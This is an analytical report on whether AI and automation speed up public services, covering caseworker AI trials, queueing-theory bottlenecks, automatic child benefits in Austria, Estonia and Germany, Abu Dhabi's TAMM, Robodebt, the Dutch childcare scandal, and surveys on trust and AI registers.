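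Yet all eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and half believed that it saved them time. If the agency had used only an exit survey, as in Pennsylvania, it would have reported a success. Comparing the results with old files would also have been misleading. The quality team preferred the AI's unedited drafts to the questionnaires that the agency had originally sent, by 54% to 31%. But it also preferred the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or they may have taken more care because they had no backlog and knew that someone was watching.

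AI might still help adjudicators, despite the Colorado result. The sample was only eight people, most of them experienced. The agency also had to keep claimants' data on its own systems, so the team adapted Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024 that is far weaker than the models on sale in late 2026. A better model's output might need less editing.

Another experiment tested what happens as the AI improves. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers a test of 45 difficult questions about food benefits in California. The caseworkers were employed by Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for the benefits, not by the government. A randomly chosen 31 answered alone, while the other 94 saw a suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance and varied the share that were right, from 53% for some caseworkers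 to 100% for others.

Caseworkers who answered alone got 49% right. Those given suggestions that were almost always right (96% to 100%) scored 76%, but they would have done far better by copying the suggestions. Caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad ones, so they rejected many correct answers and accepted many wrong ones. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by about two thirds.

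The suggestions saved almost no time. Caseworkers typically took 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without, even though they did not have to type a request to the chatbot. Better models would improve accuracy up to a point, but they might not make people faster as long as a person has to read and judge each answer. People may also stop using such a tool. In a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, use tended to decline, according to a summary of *Helping the Helpers* on the Digital Government Hub.

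Listed together, the trials show smaller savings where researchers timed the work themselves.

| Staff | Tool | Comparison | Measure of time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 Pennsylvania state employees | ChatGPT Enterprise, results in March 2025 | None | Exit survey | 95 minutes saved a day |
| 20,000 UK government employees | Microsoft 365 Copilot, late 2024 | None | Users' estimates | 26 minutes saved a day |
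| 3,549 staff of the UK benefits department | Microsoft 365 Copilot, October 2024 to March 2025 | 2,535 non-users, not randomly chosen | Staff estimates | 10 to 19 minutes a day, apparently per task |
| 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles | Prepared suggestions, May to July 2025 | 31 of the 125, randomly chosen | Timed by computer | 1 second saved per question |
| 8 adjudicators in Colorado | Adapted Llama 3 8B, published in March 2026 | The same people in weeks without the tool | Timed by computer | 4 seconds saved per questionnaire |

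Differences between the tasks, as well as in how savings were measured, may explain the pattern. Summarising a long report is easier to speed up than deciding what to ask an employer, and the timed British test of report summaries did find a large saving. Office staff who mostly read and write probably do save some time.

### What happened to the saved time

None of these trials measured whether residents got a decision sooner. The Department for Work and Pensions could not have done so, because it gave Copilot to central office staff but not to job centre staff. Of the staff who used it, 89% said they spent the time they saved on other work. In interviews they mentioned project delivery, strategic planning and support for senior leaders, which may be useful but does not get benefit claims paid.

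The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot noticed no improvement. But it collected little data on the question, so these findings are weak evidence either way.

A survey of 3,362 public employees in March 2025 points in the same direction. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, found that 79% of users said AI had made them more productive, but only 29% said that more was now expected of them. If four in five users were much more productive, more of their managers would presumably have noticed and given them extra work. More than 70% of generative AI users wrote emails with it, while work directly with the public was among the least common uses. The sample came from an online panel and was not representative.

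The clearest measurement of what customers gain comes from a private company, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. *Generative AI in Action (2026)* describes a randomised experiment with its customer service agents. Agents with an AI assistant replied faster, and the perceived quality of the service rose. But the assistant did not reduce "customer retrials", the experiment's objective measure of whether the service had worked. A government agency could also get better ratings without solving more problems, and a satisfaction survey would not reveal this.

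### The bottleneck argument

Even a real saving in staff time may do little to shorten an applicant's wait. Suppose a resident waits 30 working days for a building permit, but officers spend only two hours on the file. The rest of the time, the file is in a queue or held up until the applicant sends forgotten documents or another agency, such as the fire service, approves it.

If the stages follow one another, the total time is:

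total = queue + staff work + missing documents + outside approval

An AI assistant that halves the staff work saves one hour. Its effect on the 30-day wait depends almost entirely on whether it also shortens the queue.

In an office with enough officers, someone opens each file as soon as it arrives, so there is practically no queue to shorten. If waiting for missing documents takes 8 days and the fire service then takes 22, saving an officer one hour shortens the 30-day wait by only an hour, which the applicant will not notice. If the fire service reviews the file at the same time as the permit office and takes longer, the saved hour does not shorten the wait at all.

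An office that is short of staff is very different. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for one officer who takes files in order, when applications arrive at random and some take much longer than others:

average queue = *s* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Here *s* is the average work per file in hours, and *u* is the share of the officer's time that incoming files take up. If *s* is 2 and *u* is 0.99, the average wait is 2 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 198 hours, or about 25 eight-hour working days. Halving the work per file also halves *u*, to 0.495. The average wait is then 1 × 0.495 / 0.505, or slightly less than one hour.

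| | Enough officers | Too few officers |
|---|---|---|
| Queue for an officer | None | 25 days |
| Missing documents | 8 days | 3 days |
| Outside approval | 22 days | 2 days |
| Staff work | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Total before | About 30 days | About 30 days |
| Total after halving staff work | One hour less | About 5 days |

So the same tool saves an hour in one office and 25 days in the other. Much smaller savings also matter where officers are nearly always busy. Cutting the work per file by 5%, from 2 hours to 1.9, would eventually shorten the average wait from 25 days to less than 4. Five per cent of an eight-hour day is 24 minutes, close to what British Copilot users said they saved.

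The queue takes time to shrink. The officer in the example has a backlog of about 98 files. Halving the work would clear it in roughly five weeks. With a 5% saving, the officer would finish only one extra file every four days, so the queue would take more than a year to shrink to its new length. The formula also leaves out that managers order overtime when queues get long and that some applicants give up. Still, in most queues, a small saving matters most where staff have almost no slack.

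*Due Process on Hold* (2026) applies queueing theory to Americans trying to get food benefits. Such a model can represent AI as either shorter service times or a new way for people to serve themselves.

### Finding the constraint

A permit office can usually tell what is causing a wait from dates it already has. If most of the 30 days pass between an application's arrival and an officer first opening it, staff time is the constraint. If officers open files promptly and then send them elsewhere, the office should look at how often applications arrive incomplete and how long the other agency takes.

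The other agency may have a queue of its own. If the fire service can approve four files a day and the permit office starts sending it six, applicants will wait at the fire service instead. So an office that has removed one bottleneck has to check where the next one is.

Managers also have to let officers spend the saved hours on permits. If they move an officer to another team because of the new tool, the remaining officers will be as busy as before and the queue will stay. The queue will also stay if easier permits attract more applications. Most staff in a ministry's central offices presumably write briefings rather than handle files, so saving them time will not shorten any queue of residents.

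Colorado's unemployment claims resemble the first office, at least when the parties disagree. Magesh and colleagues write that establishing the facts can take weeks, depending on how quickly claimants and employers reply. An adjudicator writes the questions in minutes, so even a tool that wrote them instantly would barely shorten the wait. The researchers had hoped that better questions would reduce the number of rounds of questions, which could save far more time than faster drafting. They could not measure this because the trial used old claims and nobody sent the questions.

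### Hammer and re-engineering

The idea that organisations should remove work before they automate it is much older than generative AI. Michael Hammer, a management consultant and former computer science professor, made it famous in a 1990 Harvard Business Review article, *Reengineering Work: Don't Automate, Obliterate*. He argued that companies got disappointing results from heavy spending on computers because they used them to speed up procedures designed for paper. Accenture makes largely the same argument about governments and AI.

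One of Hammer's examples was Ford's accounts payable department, which employed more than 500 people in North America to pay suppliers. Its clerks spent most of their time on cases where the order, the delivery record and the supplier's invoice did not match. Ford first planned to cut the staff by about a fifth with better computer systems. Then its managers saw that Mazda, a smaller company, did the same job with five people. Ford stopped using invoices. A clerk at the loading dock checked each delivery against a database of orders, and if the two matched, the computer arranged the payment. Hammer reported a 75% cut in staff.

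He also mentioned an insurer that estimated that an application spent 22 days in its offices, during which people worked on it for 17 minutes. Halving those 17 minutes would have done little to shorten the wait, unless the applications were waiting because the staff were overloaded. Hammer blamed the delay on handoffs between departments. Another insurer gave nearly all the work on each application to one person with access to all the necessary information, and the usual time fell from between 5 and 25 days to between 2 and 5.

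A consultant chose these success stories to support his argument. They show that removing steps can achieve far more than speeding them up, but they don't show how often that happens.

### The risk of large redesigns

The best-known figure for how often re-engineering fails comes from Hammer. In *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993), he and James Champy estimated that 50% to 70% of organisations that tried it did not get the dramatic results they wanted. They called the estimate unscientific, and it concerned companies rather than public offices, but both men had good reason to make the method look successful.

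Governments have reason to expect more trouble than companies when they change how they work. Ford could tell its suppliers to stop sending invoices, but a permit office has no power to stop the fire service from inspecting plans, and it may need a new law before the two can share a database. The office also has to keep serving everyone during the change, including people with unusual cases that the new system's designers did not think of.

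Failures can also do serious harm. In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer model to identify fraudulent claims. Magesh and colleagues cite it as a warning because the system falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000. It counts as a redesign here because it changed who or what identified suspected fraud. A writing assistant for the agency's letters could hardly have done as much harm. This single case is not evidence of how often redesigns fail.

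A simple calculation helps to compare the two approaches. If a redesign succeeds with probability *p*, saves *G* days when it works and adds *L* days when it fails, the expected saving is:

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

In the first permit office, a new system that made the fire service's approval automatic could save 22 days. If it had a 40% chance of success, the middle of Hammer and Champy's range, it would be worth trying for the sake of speed as long as a failure added less than about 15 days. An AI assistant would save that office only an hour, so even a risky redesign could be the better choice. In the second office, the assistant could remove most of the wait by itself, and a large redesign would risk those gains to save a few more days.

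The calculation leaves out money and the harm from wrong decisions, which would often matter more than the number of days, as they did in Michigan.

Past experience does not clearly favour gradual improvement either. Esnaashari and colleagues cite official figures showing that productivity in UK public services grew by only 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019, or about 4.5% over the whole period, despite two decades of digital programmes. Those years included both big projects and many small improvements, so the figure gives little support to either approach.

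Many useful redesigns are small, however. The first permit office could send plans to the fire service on the day they arrive instead of waiting for the missing documents. If the fire service can work with an incomplete file, that change alone would save up to 8 days without any AI. Magesh and colleagues suggest a similar change for unemployment claims, where an AI tool could check a claim while the person is still filling in the form and ask for whatever is missing. Claimants would get these questions earlier, which would directly address the main delay. An agency could try the tool on a randomly chosen share of new claims, measure the days to a decision, and switch it off if it did not shorten the wait.

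## Services redesigned so that people need not apply

The proactive child benefit that Anglada recommends already exists. Austria has paid its family allowance without an application since 2015, Estonia introduced a similar service in 2019, and Germany will follow in 2027. All three countries link government registers and apply fixed rules to the records, which does not require AI.

### Austria's family allowance

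Until 2015, Austrian parents had to apply to the tax office for the allowance. Now the process starts when a registry office enters a birth in the Central Civil Status Register. The interior ministry then sends the data to the tax authorities, according to the *Checklist* on the Austrian government's website, oesterreich.gv.at. Their computers check whether the family qualifies. If it does and no information is missing, the parents get a letter and the money at the same time.

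*Familienbeihilfe*, a 2018 report by Austria's court of audit, the Rechnungshof, describes how the system compares the birth record with social insurance data and the register of residents. If a record or a bank account number is missing, the system sends the parents a letter asking for it. They return the letter with the missing information and don't have to file an application.

Austria's Parliament had to change the law first, because a 1967 act allowed payment only on application. It added a section that lets the tax office grant the allowance on its own initiative after a birth. Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to the draft, state that parents have no legal right to automatic payment. The drafters feared that a data connection might fail and leave the tax office in breach of its duty.

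Some families must still apply, including those whose child was born abroad. JUSLINE's *§ 10 FLAG*, a copy of the relevant section, shows that parents of a severely disabled child have to apply separately for a higher allowance. Every family also has to apply for the childcare allowance, a different benefit for parents of young children, because parents choose between several versions of it and no register can make that choice for them. The full amount depends on ten medical examinations of the mother and child.

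The auditors found that in 2016 Austria's tax authorities handled about 60% of registered births without any contact with the parents. They add "about 84,000 cases" in brackets. This is almost certainly the total number of registered births, not the number handled without contact, because Austria had only about 88,000 births that year. Sixty percent of 84,000 is about 50,000 families who did not have to do anything.

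The Austrian Federal Ministry of Finance's *Automatic Family Allowances without Application* says the service is relevant to about 80,000 families a year and "will save" citizens 39,000 hours a year. That is roughly half an hour per family, which is believable for a form and its attachments. But the wording reads as a forecast, and the claim was still on the ministry's website in 2026, more than ten years after the service launched.

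The two ministries responsible built the service in about six months, as an early part of a larger project called FABIAN to replace software from 1993. They had started planning the larger system in 2003 and had abandoned or interrupted the work three times by the end of 2012. The full system went into operation in March 2021 and had cost about €13.5 million, according to a speech in the Austrian Parliament. Parents would have waited another six years for the service if the ministries had released everything at once.

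The new service checked a family's entitlement at birth, but payments then ran through the old software, which could not compare its records with other registers. In one case the auditors picked at random, the tax office was still paying for a child who had not been registered in Austria since 2009, and it had planned its next routine check for 2018. At the 2016 rate of €197.20 a month, each year of these payments cost almost €2,400. That child was born long before the automatic service began, but the same thing could happen with a family that never applied.

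### Estonia's family benefits

Estonia's Social Insurance Board launched its proactive family benefits service on 14 October 2019. The board describes the service in *Pro-active Family Benefits*, an entry in the OECD's collection of public-sector innovations. Every night, the board's system searches the population register for new births. It takes the names of the child and the parents, retrieves the parents' income and employment from the tax authority, and checks several other registers. It then calculates which benefits the family can receive and emails the parents an offer, with congratulations that mention the baby by name.

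The parents log in, look at the completed offer and confirm it. They can change the bank account or leave a benefit to the other parent. Logging in identifies them, so nobody has to sign anything. Previously, the board's staff retrieved the same information from the same registers by hand during office hours.

The board calls this "100% proactive", which is a slight overstatement because a parent who ignores the email gets nothing. The law goes further for some families. Under the version of the *Family Benefits Act* (2016) in force until 30 September 2026, the board granted the monthly allowances for a second or later child without any application, but only if it was already paying an allowance for the previous child and both children had the same parents. The money went to the parent who already received the previous child's allowance. That parent had 14 days to refuse, and the other parent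 could apply instead within the same period. Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, added these rules to the Act in 2018.

The act still required an application for a first child, and confirming the offer presumably counts as one. Benefits for families from outside the EU end when their residence permit expires, and they must reapply each time they renew it, according to the Estonian Social Insurance Board's *Family benefits for non-EU arrivals*. If family members' permits end on different dates, they must reapply after each renewal.

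The board reports that processing an application used to take about two hours and that getting the benefit now takes about 30 seconds. The comparison is unfair because the two hours include work by both staff and parents, while the 30 seconds cover only the parent's clicks. Technology supplier Nortal's *Estonia moves towards a seamless society with proactive public services* puts the old processing time at up to 65 minutes per application. If that covers staff time alone, parents would have spent about 55 minutes. The board also reports an average user rating of 9.8 out of 10 but doesn't say how many people answered.

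Even if the saving is greatly exaggerated, it is large compared with the few seconds caseworkers gained in the timed AI trials. Parents and staff no longer have to look up what the parents are entitled to.

### What the services did for take-up

Accenture presents proactive services as a way to reach people, but in Estonia 97% of parents already applied for family benefits before payment became automatic. The change could therefore raise take-up by at most three percentage points. The German government's estimates likewise assume that practically every birth already leads to an application. Child benefit is the easiest benefit to automate because it is well known and almost every family qualifies, but for the same reasons it is one of the benefits where people need automation least.

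The few families who miss out can still lose a lot of money, because Estonia backdates a late claim by no more than six months. A family with a third child was entitled to €100 a month for that child and €450 a month as a large family, so parents who applied a year late would lose about €3,300. The automatic rule for later children protects these families.

Accenture's advice would be better aimed at benefits that many entitled people never claim. But these benefits often depend on income, rent or health, which change frequently and which registers record late or not at all.

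### Germany's plan for 2027

Germany has made the most detailed public estimate of what a proactive benefit would save. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines antragslosen Kindergeldes* (2026), the government's bill, estimates that 40% of child benefit applications would become unnecessary. Parents would avoid about 307,000 applications a year at 40 minutes each, saving 205,000 hours. The state would not save money, at least at first, because annual administrative costs are expected to rise by €147,000, on top of €1.9 million to set up the service.

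When the Federal Central Tax Office issues a newborn's tax number, it will send the data to the family benefits office. That office will pay if it has all the relevant facts and bank account details and has no doubts about the claim. Otherwise it will send the parents a pre-filled form, as it has done since 2024.

At first the office will pay automatically only if the child lives in Germany and at least one parent works there. If a parent works in another EU country, that country may have to pay first, and Germany might owe only the difference or nothing. The drafters rejected automatic payment for every birth because they did not believe the state could always recover money paid by mistake.

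The Bundestag passed the bill on 9 July 2026 with changes that give the office wider access to data. Under the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Einführung eines antragslosen Kindergeldes* (2026), the office may also get a missing account number from the agencies that pay unemployment and basic income benefits. Hesse (2026), in *Bundesrat beschließt antragsloses Kindergeld ab 2027*, reported the upper house's approval on 25 September. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Before the bill passed, the Bundestag said the government planned to start with second and later children in March and add first children in November.

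| | Austria | Estonia | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | May 2015 | October 2019 | 2027 |
| Trigger | Birth entered in the civil status register | Birth found in the nightly search of the population register | Newborn receives a tax number |
| What parents do | Nothing, if the data are complete | Confirm an offer for a first child; nothing for most later children | Nothing, if the data are complete |
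| Who still has to act | Parents of children born abroad; parents with missing data | Parents of first children; non-EU families after each permit renewal | Parents with no known bank account; many families with ties abroad |
| Effect | About 60% of births handled without contact (audit, 2016) | Two hours cut to 30 seconds (the agency's figure) | 40% fewer applications (forecast) |

### Abu Dhabi's AutoGov

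Abu Dhabi offers an AI service, AutoGov, that renews licences, pays utility bills and books routine medical appointments. Users first set their preferences, and AutoGov then acts without a new request each time. It is part of TAMM, the emirate's app and website for more than 1,100 public and private services from over 30 government bodies and some companies. TAMM's operator, the Department of Government Enablement (2025), announced AutoGov in October 2025.

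Apolitical's *TAMM*, a case study published on a website for public servants, describes the wider system. The department built TAMM with Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and added an AI assistant in 2024. The assistant uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer in more than 90 languages. In 2025 the department said the assistant could also complete many services itself, whereas before it had only guided people to a form.

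The department's review of the year, published in January 2026, gave these figures for TAMM as a whole:

- TAMM had 3.8 million users.
- AI resolved 95% of requests.
- Conversational AI completed more than 1.9 million service cases.
- TAMM resolved 90% of requests within a day.
- Satisfaction was 92.5%.
- Residents avoided more than 36 million visits to government offices in a year.

Apolitical gives no separate result for AutoGov, so nobody outside the department can tell how many people have switched it on, how often it makes a mistake or how much time it saves. The general figures are also hard to interpret. "Resolved" could mean that a resident got a licence or that the assistant answered a question and the resident gave up. The 36 million avoided visits come to more than nine for each of the 3.8 million users. The department probably counted every online transaction as an avoided visit,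 although many people would have phoned, combined several errands in one visit or not bothered.

The department's larger aim is for Abu Dhabi to become the world's first "AI-native government" by 2027, but it has published no test for whether the emirate has succeeded.

AI clearly helps in some parts of TAMM, such as understanding a spoken request in Urdu or reading a scanned document. It is less clear that AutoGov's typical tasks need it. Banks have paid regular bills by direct debit for decades, and an ordinary rule can likewise renew a licence with a known expiry date and a fixed fee. A government could also make the licence valid for longer. AutoGov renews the licence for the resident, but the state still requires the renewal.

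One of TAMM's simplest and most useful features lets a resident photograph a broken streetlight. The app sends the picture to the right department, which can't close the request until the resident confirms the repair. The Next Web's *Abu Dhabi already runs its government on AI* describes this feature but is otherwise wary of the model. It points out that a ruling family that controls both the state and the economy can force agencies to work together, and that an app that handles every renewal and fine gives the state a detailed record of people's lives. The point about political control is partly right, but Austria and Estonia linked their registers under elected governments. They did it for a few benefits at a time, with a separate legal basis, and Austria took far longer over its wider system.

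### Accenture's contact centre case

The evidence from Accenture's own client, the agency that merged its contact centres, is thinner. Sisto and colleagues report the 23% fall in abandoned calls but not how many callers gave up before the change. A fall of that size would leave about 23 in 100 callers hanging up if 30 did before, or almost eight if 10 did.

The agency also made several changes at the same time. Besides the single number and speech recognition, it launched a virtual assistant for more than two million conversations and gave staff a record of each caller's earlier contacts. Any of these changes could have reduced the number of abandoned calls, as could hiring more staff or receiving fewer calls that year. The virtual assistant may have shortened the phone queue by answering people with easy questions. That would benefit other callers, but it would not show that merging the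 centres helped.

The other numbers are hard to reconcile. Sisto and colleagues write that the software routes nearly 90% of calls and routed 30,000, which implies about 33,000 calls in all. That is very few for an agency with two million assistant conversations, so the figures probably cover different periods.

Like Hammer's examples, this is a success story that a consultant chose. It shows that an agency can merge its phone lines and have fewer callers hang up, but not what a typical client should expect. A lower abandonment rate also does not mean that callers got what they needed, because a caller who stays on the line can still be sent to the wrong team. Monthly figures for the year before and the year after the change, including the number of people who had to call again, would make the case much more useful.

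### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used the same basic method as the Austrian allowance. Computers compared records from two agencies, applied a rule and acted without anyone asking them to. But Robodebt was meant to find people who had been overpaid benefits and make them repay the money.

Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with the annual income the tax office had recorded. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. If the two records differed and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the system divided the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

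Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and claimed unemployment benefit from January to June, correctly reporting no income for those months. The system would spread her earnings over the whole year and count A$1,000 as income in every fortnight, including those in which she had claimed. She would then receive a demand for money she did not owe. Averaging is accurate only for people whose income stays much the same all year, which is rarely true of people who lose their jobs.

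The redesign also removed work that had protected people. Staff used to investigate mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier.

In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it. The scheme estimated people's fortnightly income by dividing their annual income by 26. In July 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

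### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents did apply for childcare benefits, but the tax authority decided on its own initiative whom to suspect of fraud. From 2013 it used a risk model trained on past cases to score applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the childcare agency they used.

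A harsh reading of the law then turned small mistakes into large debts. A family that had received €10,000 and could not prove that it had paid €500 of its own share might have to return all of it. Many parents owed tens of thousands of euros, and the authority refused many of them a payment plan because it had labelled them fraudsters.

The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. That December, a parliamentary committee reported that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law in its treatment of the parents. The government resigned in January 2021. Dutch authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

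Both schemes predate the generative AI that governments are now buying. Robodebt used no AI, and the Dutch model was an older kind of machine learning that only selected files for people to examine and decide on. A more capable model might have selected files better, but it would not have changed the rule that made parents repay everything.

### Errors in payments and errors in demands

Mistakes in automatic decisions usually do more harm when an agency is demanding money than when it is paying it out. Suppose 1% of the records behind 80,000 automatic decisions are wrong. If the Austrian tax office misses 800 new families, each can still apply, and Austria backdates the allowance by up to five years. They lose some time and have to fill in the form that everyone used to fill in. If an agency wrongly demands money from 800 families, each has to find evidence, and perhaps pay, before the agency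 admits its mistake, which is hardest for those with the least savings and the worst records.

Automatic payments can leave families owing money they never requested. A family that receives an allowance by mistake will probably spend it, and the agency may ask for it back years later. Estonia's act made repayment easier by letting the board deduct no more than 20% of a family's allowances to recover an overpayment.

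Stopping payments automatically is also risky. The Austrian ministries planned for FABIAN to halt an allowance as soon as a change in the register of residents showed that the family no longer qualified. That would have ended payments like the one for the child who left in 2009, but it would also have cut off a family whose landlord or local office had made a mistake in the register. So an agency that pays automatically might reasonably require a letter, a waiting period and a human check before an automatic stop.

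AutoGov pays bills with residents' money, so it belongs partly with the services that demand something of people. According to The Next Web, TAMM also settles parking fines, sometimes before the driver asks. Anglada told Alzaabi that the goal should be to make government services "almost invisible". That is a good aim when residents receive money but a poor one when they pay it, because a driver may never notice a wrong fine that the app pays in the background. A driver who pays by hand at least sees the fine and can object.

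### What proactive services need

An agency needs data that match the rule it applies. Child allowance meets this condition because it depends on little more than a birth, which happens once and is recorded by a registry office within days. Robodebt failed because it applied a fortnightly rule to annual data. Records also have to stay current after the first payment. Austria later linked its family allowance to more registers, including those of schools and universities, so that families with older children need to supply less proof. EIPA's *The Once-Only Principle in the Family Allowance* puts that project's budget at €1.391 million.

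Missing bank details are a more ordinary problem. German parents can store an account number with the tax office before their child is born, and the government expects the number of automatic payments to depend partly on how many parents do so.

An agency also needs legal authority to share the data and to pay without an application. Austria, Estonia and Germany all changed their laws first. The German and Austrian laws allow automatic payment but don't guarantee it, which protects the agency when a data connection fails. Parents therefore still need to be able to apply. Robodebt shows that technical access to data is not enough, since the Australian government could compare the records but had no legal basis for the debts it calculated from them.

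People must be able to refuse or change what the agency does. For a payment, an opt-out is usually enough, because few parents object to receiving an allowance and paying by default will reach those who never open their post. Parents may still disagree about which of them should get it. The German office will choose one parent, and the family can change that choice for future payments without giving a reason. Where the state takes money or gives up someone's chance to object, it should ask permission first and report each action afterwards. AutoGov's preferences meet at least the first of these conditions, but Abu Dhabi has not published the details that determine how much control they give.

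Finally, people need to reach someone who can correct a mistake. TAMM has service centres and a mobile unit that visits older residents, people with disabilities and remote areas. Staff in such offices need the power to stop a payment, suspend a debt and overrule automated decisions, as well as explain the app. The first Robodebt letters did not include the phone number of the team that handled the debts. Dutch staff who dealt with parents directly often upheld the decisions that were ruining those parents.

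## Trust in government AI and whether transparency raises it

In Accenture's survey, 47% of residents trust their government to use AI responsibly, and more than 60% doubt decisions made by AI. Sisto and colleagues report both figures but not the wording of either question. The two shares add up to more than 107%, so at least 7% of residents must hold both views. These views are compatible, because a parent may doubt that a program can judge a benefit claim and still trust the benefit office to check its work.

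The two Gulf states may also raise the overall figure of 47%. If 85% of residents there trusted their governments with AI, the average for the other twelve countries would be about 41%.

### What other surveys asked

People can trust AI in general, their government, or one particular use of AI, and whether they trust one reveals little about whether they trust the others. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that trust in AI varies across systems, people and contexts.

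Four other surveys show how much the question matters. The British research foundation Nesta commissioned a poll of 2,050 UK adults, which Peach and Berditchevskaia date to November 2025. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) surveyed 3,308 adults in Great Britain in August 2025. The OECD added a question on AI to its 2025 trust survey, which covered 33 member countries according to *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), and published the results in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 adult US citizens in spring 2026.

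| Survey | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sisto and colleagues | Wording not published; reported as trusting their government to use AI responsibly | 47% trust it |
| Nesta | Reported as trusting the public sector to use AI responsibly | 40% trust it |
| ONS | "trust the government to use artificial intelligence (AI) to complete some of its tasks" | 29% agree, 27% neither, 43% disagree |
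| OECD | On agencies' future use of AI: "how confident are you that they will achieve the following outcomes?" | Confident of better-tailored services 43%, human oversight 37%, fair treatment 35%, transparency 34%, privacy 32% |
| YouGov | How much people trust AI to "make ethical decisions" | 23% a great deal or a fair amount, 64% not much or not at all |

Nesta's poll has the wording closest to Accenture's, and its 40% is almost the same as the estimate of 41% outside the Gulf. The ONS figure is 11 points lower, although both surveys covered Britain within about three months of each other. The ONS drew its sample at random from people who had answered its earlier surveys, so its result deserves more weight. But its respondents could choose "neither agree nor disagree", and 27% did. The other 53% in Accenture's survey may likewise include many people with no opinion. In the OECD's survey,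 up to a quarter of answers were neutral or "do not know".

YouGov's 64% is close to Accenture's "more than 60%", but YouGov's question does not mention government. Americans who said they distrust AI's ethics may have been thinking of a chatbot or a self-driving car.

Attitudes to government AI vary much more between uses than between these surveys. The ONS found that 68% of adults would be comfortable with AI updating train timetables during disruptions, but only 24% with AI reviewing who is eligible for a driving licence. An agency that plans to use AI for benefit claims should expect reactions closer to those for licence reviews, whatever the national level of trust.

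The OECD found that people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI. But countries with high trust are not consistently more optimistic than others, so even a widely trusted government can't assume that the public will welcome its AI.

### Accenture's remedy and how common registers are

Africanews mentions public registers, Puri and Lee favour clearer explanations, and Sisto and colleagues recommend visible privacy commitments and an easy way to reach a person. None of them reports a test of whether these measures raise trust.

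In the OECD's survey, only 32% of people expect government AI to keep personal information safe, the lowest figure for any of the six outcomes. People who are confident in how public bodies handle data are more optimistic about government AI, which offers some support for the idea that data protection raises trust. However, both answers come from the same questionnaire, so general goodwill towards the government could explain the link. Ripamonti's doctoral review of research on government transparency found that this problem is common. Observational studies often link transparency to higher trust, while experiments give more ambiguous results.

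The OECD found that only 6 of 36 members have an open register, while 11 have a law or other formal standard on algorithmic transparency. Canada, Estonia, France, South Korea, the Netherlands and the UK have both, and 25 countries have neither. Yet 21 of the 36 say algorithmic transparency is important.

The countries at the top of Accenture's index do not owe their position to public-sector AI registers. Das and Guha (2026) searched every country for nationwide registers and inventories in mid-2026 for *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*. They found national sources in 17 countries, but none in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Singapore's source is a catalogue of technology on offer, and almost half of its entries come from one university.

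Trust also varies among countries with registers. More than 40% of people in the UK and Estonia have low confidence in their government's use of AI, while South Koreans are more positive than most. This comparison can't show that registers fail to raise trust, because a government may set one up in response to public distrust.

### What a register entry contains

Das and Guha counted 1,507 records in the Dutch national register and 133 in the British one. Every register they compared names each system and the organisation responsible for it. Only the French and Dutch forms have a field for the legal basis, and only the American one has a field for appeals. They found a field for risks only in the Dutch and American forms, although the OECD says British entries cover risks and how agencies reduce them.

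The American form asks for 21 of the 23 kinds of information that Das and Guha looked for, more than any other form, but its fields are only 55% complete on average.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied one entry closely. It is in the register of a Dutch municipality that they do not name, and it covers Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies written legal rules, so it belongs in an algorithm register even though it does not learn from data. The entry describes:

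- the datasets that Avola uses
- the articles of law behind its rules
- the caseworker's role in making the final decision
- how to complain or request official documents

The register also states that the municipality has assessed the tool's effects on data protection and fundamental rights. But it omits the findings, who took part, and whether the assessments still apply to the current version. The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment from the municipality. In it, officials had answered a question about error measures by writing that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The municipality was not tracking errors, and the register did not disclose this.

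A resident who has lost welfare benefits would learn even less of what matters to them. They would learn from the entry that a caseworker makes the final decision, but not which fact led to the refusal or whether the caseworker had time to check it.

The registers are probably far from complete. Das and Guha looked for the same systems in national registers and in Public Sector Tech Watch, a separate collection of European cases.

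| Country | Records in the national register | Records in the European collection | Confirmed matches | Share of the European collection's records found in the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 5% |
| UK | 133 | 135 | 6 | 4% |
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 74% |

The very low Dutch and British shares do not mean that agencies are hiding 95% of their systems, because the European collection includes many pilots, while 91% of Dutch records describe systems in operation. The researchers may also have missed matches where two sources use different names for the same system.

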